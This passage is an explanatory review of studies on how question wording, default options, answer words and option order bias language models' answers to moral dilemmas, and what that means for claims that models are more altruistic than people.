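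Because there are four results and only three unknowns, we can check whether the influences add. If they do, the first and third log-odds should have the same sum as the second and fourth. Here both sums are about 2.00. A clear mismatch would mean that the pull towards "no" depends on the default, or that the model interprets one of the questions differently from how the researcher intended.

That second problem is likely with any single story. "Quit" suggests giving up, while "let it stand" is unusual and slightly formal, and the calculation would count any effect of these associations as a pull towards a word. Huang's main experiment uses twelve matched pairs of wordings for each dilemma and changes only one word, asking whether the model approves or opposes a course of action. Huang also tried exchanging the whole question, as the job story does, which sounds more natural but changes more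 than the answer word. *W* can also include effects other than the word's. If every prompt ends with "answer yes or no", a preference for the last option would look the same as a preference for "no".

The four questions do not show whether a model is altruistic only when altruism requires no act. In the example, averaging the log-odds for each default gives an altruistic rate of 90% when altruism requires no act and 46% when it requires one. If people chose the altruistic option about 50% of the time in both cases, the model would seem more altruistic than people only in the first. The researcher would still need the story with two contracts and no default.

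Another possible influence is status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. *CogBias* (2026), a paper about cognitive biases in language models, credits Ritov and Baron with separating it from omission bias in a 1992 experiment. Doing nothing usually preserves the status quo, but in the version with the resignation it means losing your job. In all four questions the altruistic choice is to keep the job you already have, so a model that simply favoured the status quo would seem altruistic every time, and the calculation would add this bias to *A*.

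A second story, in which the altruistic option is the change, could remove the problem. For example, you have a pleasant job, and your employer wants to move you to an unpleasant one that helps many people. In one version the move happens only if you accept it, and in the other it goes ahead unless you object. A dislike of change counts against altruism in this story, so averaging the estimates of *A* from the two stories would cancel its effect, if the dislike is equally strong in both.

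## Experiments that reverse what happens by default

Reversing what happens by default in each story would show whether the default caused the jump from about 50% to 99.25% altruism that 404 Media reports. Cheung and colleagues did this with moral dilemmas, and Lee and colleagues did it on a larger scale in OMIT, their set of 218 paired stories. Neither study appears to include the nine collective-action problems.

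### Paired frames

Paired frames are two versions of one story that have the same outcomes but reverse the default or the wording of the question. In standard dilemmas, respecting a moral rule means doing nothing, as Baron and Goodwin (2020) also note in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. When the default is reversed, respecting the rule no longer means doing nothing.

Lee and colleagues give a story about a debt as an example of a pair. You owe money to a close relative and have promised to repay it, but the relative is now very successful and you are struggling. In the first version, you have not started the repayment and are asked whether you will. In the second, you have already scheduled a bank transfer for tomorrow morning and are asked whether you will cancel it. In both versions, you are told that repaying would keep your promise but strain your finances, while not repaying would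 break your promise but spare your finances.

| Will you start the repayment? | Will you cancel the transfer? | Result | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | You repay in both versions | Frame-consistent |
| No | Yes | You keep the money in both versions | Frame-consistent |
| No | No | You keep the money in the first version and repay in the second | No to both (omission bias) |
| Yes | Yes | You repay in the first version and keep the money in the second | Yes to both (action bias) |

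A respondent who cares about the outcome has to answer "yes" to one question in a pair and "no" to the other. Three rates, which add up to 100%, summarise a model's answers: the share of pairs with "no" to both questions, the share with "yes" to both, and the share that are frame-consistent. A high frame-consistent rate shows only that the model sticks to an outcome, so a model that kept the money every time would score 100%.

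Reversing the default usually changes something else as well. If you have scheduled the transfer, you have presumably already decided to repay, which could be a reason to let it go through. Similarly, in the story of the injured deer, you might be unwilling to have an animal killed on your say-so, but also feel that you have no right to stop a friend who has decided to do it and knows how to do it humanely. Answering "no" to both questions would then express a view about your own responsibility. The rate of "no to both" answers is therefore not quite an error rate, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

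### Studies 2 and 3

Cheung and colleagues preregistered Study 2 (474 participants) and Study 3 (491 participants), recording their plans before they collected the data.

For Study 2, Cheung and colleagues rewrote moral dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and checked whether the answers stayed the same. Lee and colleagues describe this material as 13 pairs of vignettes, in which the chooser could start something in one version and stop it in the other. They say Cheung and colleagues counted a pair as showing omission bias only if the respondent chose inaction in both versions.

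The researchers also reworded the question without changing which option required action. In a story about whistleblowing, for example, they could ask "Would you report your employer?" or "Would you keep quiet?". Reporting requires action under either wording, so a respondent who answers "no" to both contradicts themselves, and a preference for inaction can't explain it.

The models again showed a stronger bias towards inaction than people did, and most of them also leaned towards "no", which people did not. In the 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean towards "no". Dolan reports that people's answers were somewhat sensitive to wording but relatively stable. Neither the abstracts nor the press accounts give the size of the omission bias for people or for any single model.

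Study 3 used everyday conflicts, such as helping a roommate or choosing between a partner and friends. They were adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. According to 404 Media, the yes-no bias, measured as the average gap between "yes" and "no", was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

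A gap of 33.7 points would mean, for example, that a model recommends helping the roommate 67% of the time when "no" is the helpful answer and 33% of the time when "yes" is. The wording alone would change its advice for about one user in three. The article doesn't say which model had which gap. GPT-4o is a natural guess for the smallest, 9.8 points, which is still more than twice the human figure.

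Dolan's report that people showed no such bias is compatible with a gap of 4.6 points. If each of the 491 participants had answered only one question, with half seeing each wording, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. People probably answered several questions each, which would make the estimate more precise, but the human bias is small at most.

The meaning of these gaps depends on how the questions were worded. 404 Media describes them as asking whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something, and whether the writer is in the wrong for not doing it. Someone can reasonably answer "no" to both, because many everyday choices are acceptable either way, so a model that is more reluctant than people to blame anybody would appear to have a yes-no bias. The article's story about the roommate and the important call avoids this problem. The two questions there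 are whether you leave the meeting to help and whether you stay in it rather than help, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. The gaps show real inconsistency if the researchers mostly asked about choices, but part of each gap could be leniency if they mostly asked about blame.

We can use the largest gap to estimate how much a lean towards "no" could have contributed to the 99.25% in Study 1. For an evenly balanced story, a gap of 33.7 points corresponds to a pull of 0.70 in log-odds. The previous section put the combined pull towards inaction and "no" at 2.44 on the same scale. If the pull of 0.70 also applied to the collective-action stories, rewording the questions so that the altruistic answer became "yes" would lower the models' rate from 99.25% to about 97%. The lean towards "no" would then explain very little of the result, and most of the combined pull would come from inaction.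 The 0.70 could be too low if the models had firm views about some of the everyday stories, because that would have narrowed the gaps.

### Whether these studies included self-sacrifice

Study 2 almost certainly did not include the collective-action problems. The abstract mentions only moral dilemmas, and Lee and colleagues describe 13 paired vignettes, the same number as the moral dilemmas in Study 1.

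Study 3 is closer to the subject, because leaving an important call to help a roommate is a small act of self-sacrifice. The story isn't a collective-action problem, however, since nobody else has to contribute and you gain nothing if others do the same. The abstract calls all of these stories "everyday moral dilemmas", and there is no separate altruism rate for those in which the chooser gives something up. As far as the published summaries show, Cheung and colleagues therefore never reversed the default within a collective-action story.

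### How Lee and colleagues built OMIT

Lee and colleagues started with 680 stories from MoralChoice, an existing collection, choosing those in which neither option is clearly right. They first identified the passive option, using a text-matching rule for 343 stories and a language model for another 318, and dropped the remaining 19.

GPT-5 then rewrote each story as a pair of versions. To reverse a default, the rewritten story needs a reason why something will happen unless the chooser intervenes. In some pairs, the chooser has already scheduled it. In others, a friend or colleague is about to do it, an institution is processing it, or the previous holder of the chooser's job has set it in motion. The instructions ruled out any superior as the person about to act, because a model might answer "no" out of obedience. If a friend appeared in one version, the same friend had to appear in the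 other, waiting for a decision. Four of the 661 rewritten stories were malformed, which left 657.

A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, played five philosophers: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. The final 218 stories are those on which the philosophers clearly favoured opposite outcomes. This step removed 256 stories on which all five gave the same pair of answers, and 183 on which their answers differed but they did not clearly favour opposite outcomes.

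Selecting stories for disagreement among the philosophers raised the "no to both" rate by 9 to 12 points over a random draw. Lee and colleagues checked whether something simpler could explain the effect. Choosing the 218 longest stories did not reliably raise the rate, and choosing the stories with the most kinds of harm raised it by only 2 to 5 points. The rate also rose steadily with the number of different pairs of answers that the philosophers gave. Disagreement most likely raises the rate because a model with a firm view of the outcome gives the answer that fits it in both versions, whereas an undecided model is more easily swayed by a preference for inaction or for the word "no".

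### Results for thirteen models

Lee and colleagues tested eight models in the main experiment and five more in an appendix. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, with no explanation, and saw the two versions of a story separately, so it could not adjust its second answer to match its first.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
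| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o (appendix) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (appendix) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat (appendix) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
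| Grok 4.3 (appendix) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 (appendix) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

In the main experiment, the "no to both" rate ranged from 6.3% to 55.0%. With about 218 pairs per model, the margin of error is at most about seven points, so a difference of this size is too large to be sampling error. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate of the eight models, but it answered "yes" to both far more often than any other. It was inconsistent in 29% of pairs, about the same as GLM-4.6, but usually in favour of intervening. Judging it only by its "no to both" rate would wrongly make it look the least affected by the default.

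The numbers in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In all three families the larger model had a lower "no to both" rate, by 38 points for Llama, 25 for Gemma and 11 for Qwen. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o fit the pattern, although OpenAI does not publish their sizes. Lee and colleagues decline to call this a general law, because larger models may also differ in their training data and in how their developers tuned them.

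A lower rate of inconsistency need not mean a weaker preference for "no" or inaction. The share of inconsistent pairs that were "no to both" fell with model size for Gemma (from 98% to 87%) and Llama (from 91% to 71%), but rose for Qwen (from 77% to 92%). The larger Qwen model was inconsistent less often, which seems to reflect firmer judgements about the stories rather than a weaker bias. The Qwen comparison rests on only 21 "yes to both" pairs across the two models, so it is suggestive at best.

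The appendix includes some newer models, but they don't clearly continue the decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.6 are all much newer than Llama-3.1-70B, yet they answered "no" to both questions more often. GPT-4o, one of the oldest of the thirteen models, had the best result. It was consistent in 85.3% of pairs and leaned slightly towards "yes" in the rest.

GPT-4o's result agrees with the preprint's finding that the model didn't lean towards "no", but is harder to reconcile with the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in models generally. Differences in the stories, the prompts or the version of GPT-4o could explain this. GPT-4o could also prefer both inaction and "yes", and these preferences could cancel out in OMIT, where inaction always means answering "no".

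### Four ways of prompting

Lee and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would make the eight models in the main experiment more consistent. The first told the model to think step by step before answering. The principle prompt had it state a general moral principle in one sentence, without using "yes" or "no", and then apply it to the question. The opposite prompt asked for a tentative answer, the strongest case against it, and a final answer. The reversal prompt had the model give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, judge that situation afresh, and then answer the original question.

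| Prompt | No to both | Yes to both | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Principle | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Reversal | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning and the principle prompt lowered the average "no to both" rate, and the other two raised it. It is surprising that the reversal prompt failed, since it told the model to consider exactly the change that the test makes. With that prompt, the "no to both" rate rose from 6.3% to 68.3% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and reached 96.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

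Lee and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps matters. The two harmful prompts make the model commit to a "yes" or "no" at the start, and if it chooses inaction because it is uncertain, the later steps may only supply reasons for that choice. The two helpful prompts let it work out its priorities first. This explanation fits the averages but not every model, since Llama-3.1-8B also stated a principle first and its rate rose from 49.1% to 89.6%. Among the other seven models, an average of 76% of pairs were consistent with the principle prompt, against 74% with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not test the order of the steps on its own, for example by giving the opposite prompt without the tentative answer.

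In one successful example, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients for free. The doctor can report the colleague in one version, and can withdraw a report that is about to go in in the other. When Llama-3.1-70B had to answer immediately, it did neither. After reasoning step by step, it still declined to report the colleague but chose to withdraw the report, so the patients kept their medicine in both versions.

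Many of the other changes were not improvements. With step-by-step reasoning, "no to both" fell by 16 points, but frame-consistent answers rose by only 8. "Yes to both" rose by the other 8, so half of the apparent gain was a change from one kind of inconsistency to the other. The principle prompt had the same problem, lowering "no to both" by 9 points but raising "yes to both" by 5. Llama-3.1-70B was already consistent in 84.4% of pairs, and both prompts lowered that rate, to 74.8% with step-by-step reasoning and 79.2% with the principle prompt.

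Lee and colleagues followed 517 pairs in which a model had originally answered "no" to both questions. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to "yes to both". Those 73 account for only about half of the rise in "yes to both", so at least about fifty pairs that had been consistent must have become inconsistent. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

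The researchers also searched the models' reasoning for words about principles, duties or ethical theories. These appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that became "yes to both", and 45% of those that did not change. Mentioning a principle seems to help move a model away from "no", but not specifically towards a consistent view.

In a collective-action story, this kind of shift would reverse which versions make a model look altruistic. A model that answers "yes" to both sprinkler questions turns the sprinkler on when it is off and switches it off when it is running on a timer, so it would look selfish where the altruistic outcome is the default and generous elsewhere. A prompt that replaced "no to both" with "yes to both" could therefore eliminate the excess altruism that Study 1 found without changing how much weight the model gives the town's interests.

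### From contested dilemmas to self-sacrifice

The pairs in OMIT allow a direct comparison with the 49-point jump in Study 1. When altruism is the default, a model gives the altruistic answer in every pair that is "no to both" and every pair that is consistently altruistic. When altruism requires an act, it gives the altruistic answer in every pair that is "yes to both" and, again, every pair that is consistently altruistic. The consistent pairs cancel when we subtract one rate from the other:

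altruism rate by default − altruism rate by acting = "no to both" rate − "yes to both" rate

This holds for any pair of questions in which "no" means doing nothing, and it doesn't depend on log-odds or on how the influences combine. In OMIT the difference was 54 points for Gemma-3-12B, 44 for Llama-3.1-8B and 43 for GPT-4o-mini. It averaged 24 points across the eight main models and 11 across the five in the appendix. An effect of 49 points is therefore possible, but only Gemma-3-12B showed one that large in OMIT.

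If we treat Study 1's two groups of stories as if they were versions of the same stories, we can also estimate how the models' answers would pair up. The models chose altruism 99.25% of the time when it was the default, so at most 0.75% of pairs could be consistently selfish or "yes to both". They chose it about 50% of the time when it required an act, so about half of the pairs would be consistently altruistic and about half "no to both". We can't do the same for people, because their rates of 50% and 50% fit a population in which half are always altruistic and half always selfish, but also one in which everybody is inconsistent.

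The selection of stories makes the size of the effect in Study 1 more puzzling. All five of OMIT's philosophers would probably want a household to save water in a drought, so Lee and colleagues' procedure would tend to discard a story like that. The average "no to both" rate among the discarded stories was about 12%, so the default could have changed the models' choices by at most 12 points on average. If the drought story is similar, a pull towards inaction should have little effect on the models' choices in it. Other stories in Study 1, such as helping a competitor, are probably more contested, and a few of them could have produced much of the effect.

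GPT-4o is the only model that both teams certainly tested. In OMIT it answered "no" to both questions in 6.0% of pairs, so reversing the default could raise its altruism rate by at most 6 percentage points. In Study 1, if the 99.25% average weights the four models equally, GPT-4o chose altruism at least 97% of the time when it was the default. If GPT-4o was as insensitive to the default as in OMIT, it would also have chosen altruism at least 91% of the time when altruism required an act, and the other three models would have averaged only about 36%. GPT-4o would then favour altruism whether or not it was the default, at least in hypothetical stories. Alternatively, something about the stories or prompts in Study 1 may have made it far more sensitive to the default than it was in OMIT. Its rates for the individual stories in Study 1 would help distinguish between these explanations.

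OMIT can't show whether the models are more biased than people, because Lee and colleagues did not test how often human participants answer "no" to both questions in a pair. The stories are also about conflicts between moral theories, and 166 of the 218 set a utilitarian against a Kantian. None of the ten types of conflict sets self-interest against the good of a group, although individual stories, such as the one about the debt, can involve personal sacrifice.

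The "no to both" rate also reflects both a preference for inaction and a preference for the word "no", which is the last word of every story in OMIT. This matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered "no" to both questions in 39 pairs and "yes" to both in only one. Huang found that, without extended reasoning, the same model's tendency to answer "no" came almost entirely from the word and its place in the prompt.

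Researchers could extend OMIT to the four-question design by adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" They could also write new stories of the same kind in which the chooser gives something up for a group. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Lee and colleagues spent only about $25 on model calls to build all of OMIT.

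## Experiments that separate the answer word, its position and the judgment

OMIT could not distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no" or for the option printed last. Huang measured the effects of the word and its position by asking about each dilemma in many logically equivalent ways.

### How balanced questions work

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of leaving the sprinkler off? Answer yes or no." It may have judged that the sprinkler should stay off, but it may also favour the word "yes" or the option printed first.

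Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the verb and the order of the answers independently. A model with a settled view has to change its answer if "approve" becomes "oppose", but should keep it if "yes or no" becomes "no or yes". Combining the two changes gives four questions. For each order, researchers take the rate at which the model favours the sprinkler staying off when that requires a "yes" and subtract the rate when it requires a "no". If the model has no bias, the difference is zero regardless of its view on the sprinkler.

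In Huang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the gap was −91 percentage points when the options read "yes or no". The model answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. Huang's figures imply a gap of −49 points when the options read "no or yes". The effect of the word is the average of the two gaps, −70 points, because it is the same in both orders. The effect of position is half the difference between them, −21 points. A researcher who swapped "approve" for "oppose" without also reversing the options would have attributed all 91 points to the word.

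"Yes" is both a word and an affirmative reply. To separate the two, Huang told models to answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang used eight versions of the question, varying which letter stood for yes, which came first, and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". If a model still gives the affirmative reply too often, neither the letter nor its position can be the reason. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

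### The dilemmas, the questions and the models

Huang took 19 of the 20 dilemmas word for word from Cheung and colleagues and adapted the other. The dilemmas are about harming some people to help others, redistributing money and assisted dying, not collective action. Huang scores each answer only by whether it favours the greater good or a moral rule. A character who breaks the law for a good cause may be taking a personal risk, but the scores don't measure willingness to take it. The results therefore show how far the form of a question can change an answer, but they are only indirect evidence about altruism.

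The ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang ran them in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and collected 1.35 million answers, each in a separate conversation. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18. With so few dilemmas, the results are much less precise than the number of answers might suggest, and Huang's margins of error allow for this.

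Huang wrote 226 question templates, including the twelve matched approve/oppose pairs and thirteen pairs of answer labels, among them numbers, symbols and the words for yes and no in four languages. An odd phrase in any single pair of questions might affect the answer, so averaging over a group of similar questions makes it less likely that a researcher will mistake the effect of one phrase for a general bias.

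Huang also measured each model's judgment without making it choose between two words. Models rated how acceptable the two courses of action were, on scales such as 0 to 10, in 24 different ways. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance from −1 to +1. Equivalent ways of asking for a rating gave stances that typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, whereas yes-no gaps reached 0.91 on the same kind of scale. The ratings seem much steadier than the yes-no answers, though they are not free of bias.

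In a further check, models said in their own words what they would do. Two other models, from different companies, classified the 23,035 answers. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. For the typical configuration, the decisions correlated across dilemmas at 0.87 with the stances from the ratings.

This agreement makes it possible to recognise a real difference in judgment. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's stance on the sacrificial option was +0.99, against an average of about −0.67 for the other models. Huang read a sample of its raw answers and found that the free text supported the same position, which a bias towards a word or a number can't easily explain.

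### Which biases came from the surface of the question

The following table shows Huang's results for three models without extended reasoning, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean a bias towards "no" or the last option, and positive numbers in the final column mean a bias towards the affirmative reply.

| Model | Gap with "yes or no" | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull towards the affirmative reply, with letters |
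|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −91 | −70 | −21 | +4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −74 | −40 | −33 | +3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −8 | −3 | −5 | +42 |

The two Claude models had the largest apparent biases, almost entirely surface effects. When they answered with letters, they were about as likely to give the affirmative reply as the negative one. The exact size of Sonnet 4.5's gap is uncertain, because Huang's software often couldn't read its answers and only 43% of its sets of matched yes-no questions were complete.

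GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual test, with a yes-no gap of only 8 points. But when it answered with letters, it gave the affirmative reply about 71% of the time, whether the question asked if it approved or opposed. This pull towards the affirmative reply appeared with every set of labels Huang tried in this design and at every reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar profile, with a yes-no gap of +7 and a pull of +26, and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of +1 and a pull of +22.

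However, it is unclear whether Luna has a large hidden bias in ordinary questions. "Yes" is the affirmative reply, so a pull towards affirmative replies should appear in the gap due to the word, which was only −3. Either something cancelled the pull, or it arises mainly when a model has to translate its reply into a letter.

Huang's appendix gives a reason to doubt the size of the effect. When Huang changed the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues did, instead of one verb, Luna's pull towards the affirmative reply fell from between 38 and 42 points to between 7 and 13, with margins of error that included zero. Its pull towards the word "no" grew from 3 points to 29. The same change widened the yes-no gap from −74 to −94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −91 to −96 for Sonnet 4.5. The approve/oppose questions therefore overstated the pull towards the affirmative reply and understated the pull towards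 "no", at least compared with more natural questions.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters doesn't remove the problem either. Claude Opus 5 without extended reasoning chose "B" about 66% of the time, regardless of what it stood for. Position effects also varied. In the yes-no questions, both Google models leaned towards the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the last. The same model sometimes leaned the opposite way with other labels.

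After correcting for the number of comparisons and ignoring effects of 5 points or less, Huang still found at least one bias in 20 of the 23 configurations. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort.

### Reasoning and firm opinions

Extended reasoning made the largest surface effects much smaller. It reduced the yes-no gap by 70 points for Sonnet 4.5, 31 for Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Opus 5. But with maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its bias towards the last option while keeping its bias towards the word "no". Luna's bias towards the affirmative reply fell from 42 to 22 as its reasoning effort rose, but its yes-no gap stayed at 7 to 9 points, so measuring only the gap would have missed the change.

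Asking for reasoning also doesn't guarantee it. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of calls, and Luna did none on 60%. When a study compares "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" versions of a model, both may therefore have answered immediately.

The same bias produces a smaller gap when a model has a firm opinion, and Huang's formula for the probability of favouring a course of action allows for this:

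*p* = σ((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, *θ* is the stance from the ratings, *m* is how far the form of the question shifts it, and *s* is how gradually the answer changes with stance.

This affects how to interpret the small gaps in three models. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its small gap is fairly good evidence of a small bias. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the formula suggests that its firm judgments hid a bias towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first option. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that its answers gave little information about whether it was biased. For the same reason, the Study 1 stories in which altruism was the default would be poorly suited to detecting a yes-no bias.

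### "Should" against "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested whether models handle a statement and its negation consistently. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with the statement that "he should rob the store", or that he "should not".

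Two longer statements also mentioned the goal: he should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store, or he should not save her if it means robbing the store. Each model responded 30 times to every version at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 26,880 answers. The models gave their decision before explaining it.

Elkins and Chun counted an answer as favouring the robbery if the model agreed that he should do it or disagreed that he should not. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest rate of favouring the action across the four statements minus the lowest. The index is 0 if the wording has no effect and 1 if it reverses the answer completely.

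| Statement | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should pursue the goal even if he must do it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not pursue the goal if he must do it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.20, and the non-reasoning version scored 0.47. Answers shifted more in dilemmas about business and finance than in medical ones, but two dilemmas per field are too few to support much of a conclusion. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the models more consistent.

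The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the longer statements differ by more than a negation. The four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time. Elkins and Chun interpret this as a failure to register the "not". A model that registered the "not" but tended to answer "disagree" would produce the same pattern, and the design cannot distinguish between these explanations. The Chinese models instead agreed with opposite statements slightly too often.

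Disagreeing with both statements isn't always a contradiction, since someone might think that robbing the store is permissible but not required. Two people coded 198 answers, and the final coding put only one in that category. In the same coding, 39 of the 102 answers that the index counted as favouring the action did not endorse it. All nine such answers to the plain "should" statement were real endorsements, but 26 of the 57 to the longer "should not" statement were not.

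The same problem could affect an advice prompt about self-sacrifice. If a model disagrees that a neighbour "should not" let her lawn die, it has not necessarily advised her to let it die, so counting that answer as altruistic would exaggerate the model's altruism. Asking which of two actions to take avoids the ambiguity, because not watering the lawn means letting it die.

### Agreeing and disagreeing

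Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models show acquiescence as people do. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish, for example by deciding whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun asked about each text in five ways: as a neutral choice between the two options, as a yes-no question, and with "do you agree", "don't you agree" and "do you disagree".

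Braun reports that models leaned towards "no" in English, whether it meant agreement or disagreement, but showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. If the English result is correct, it would be strong evidence that the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found extends well beyond moral questions.

However, Braun's counts don't support that interpretation well. In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 of the 3,394 English texts and the second for 1,265. It answered "no" 1,977 times when asked whether it agreed with the first option, and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. Braun compares both numbers with 1,265 and finds an increase. But answering "no" when asked whether it disagreed means choosing the first option, so 1,476 should be compared with 2,129, which is a decrease.

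A better test combines the "agree" and "disagree" questions. For each text, a consistent model would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so half of its answers would be "yes".

| Model | "Yes" answers across both questions (English) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |

On this measure, four of the five models leaned towards "yes". GPT-4o had almost no lean, which fits its result in the preprint by Cheung and colleagues. But all five models favoured the first option less when they had to agree or disagree with it than when they got the neutral question. That could be a tendency to disagree, or the neutral question, which always listed that option first, may have made it look too popular.

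Braun's results show that wording affects models' answers, and that the direction of the effect can differ between moral stories and legal texts. They are weak evidence that models in general favour the word "no".

### Labels and lopsided scenarios

The Moral Machine was a large online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024) put similar scenarios to language models and reported that most broadly shared human preferences, such as sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

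Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results with Llama 2 7B, using 50,000 scenarios. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose "(B)" or failed to give a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. The reversal was odd, because the analysis should find no preferences about people and pets in a model that always chooses "(B)".

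This happened because the scenarios were unbalanced. Where the two groups differed in size, the option that spared more people was "Case 1" 6,256 times and "Case 2" only 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour the larger group 75% of the time. For the same reason, it would have seemed to favour pets over people. When Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios in which each kind of option was equally likely to come first, some models' preferences on several dimensions almost disappeared.

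They also asked four models about the same balanced scenarios in 16 different ways, changing details such as the labels, the order and the punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of scenarios, Llama 3 8B in 1.3%, and the other two models in almost none. This is a demanding test, since one different answer is enough to make a scenario count as inconsistent. Still, changing only the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" altered 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers.

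The same model did much better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, choosing correctly about 99% of the time with the "Case" labels. So it could follow the instructions but had trouble weighing conflicting considerations. It was fairly consistent about sparing people over pets, changing its answer in an average of 16% of the relevant comparisons, but the average was 70% for sparing women over men. Like Huang's models, it was easiest to sway when it had no strong preference.

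Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld", including Takemoto's comparison with people. They recommend balancing the options and testing several versions of every prompt. They also argue that models differ fundamentally from people, whose values would not shift much with small changes to a question. Their experiments support the criticism of Takemoto's method, but they didn't test people, and their evidence covers one type of scenario and mostly small models. The results are a good reason to distrust any comparison that uses only one response format, though they don't show that all such comparisons are wrong.

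Cheung and colleagues partly met this standard by rewording questions in Studies 2 and 3, but apparently not those for the collective-action stories, so the comparison of self-sacrifice remains open to the criticism. The models' near-unanimity in Study 1 does not settle the matter either. Llama 3.1 70B was nearly unanimous in the easy scenarios because it recognised the right answer, but in one version of those scenarios Llama 2 7B chose "(B)" 99.9% of the time, although "(B)" was correct in only half of them.

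### What this means for excess altruism

Response biases like these can make models appear more altruistic than people, hide a real excess of altruism or make it look like a deficit. Suppose four models would choose the altruistic option 80% of the time if the form of the question had no effect, and people choose it 50% of the time. The table shows the rates a researcher would see if each model had the yes-no gap that Huang measured without extended reasoning. **These rates are calculated, and nobody has measured them.** The calculations treat each gap as a constant shift in log-odds on an evenly balanced story.

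| Yes-no gap taken from | Altruistic answer is "no" | Altruistic answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−91) | 99% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (−74) | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (−8) | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (+7) | 78% | 82% |

With Haiku 4.5's gap, a model that is really 30 points more altruistic than people would look 46 points more altruistic or 13 points less, depending on the question. The gap could also create the whole effect, because a model with no special lean towards altruism would choose the altruistic answer 87% of the time if that answer was always "no".

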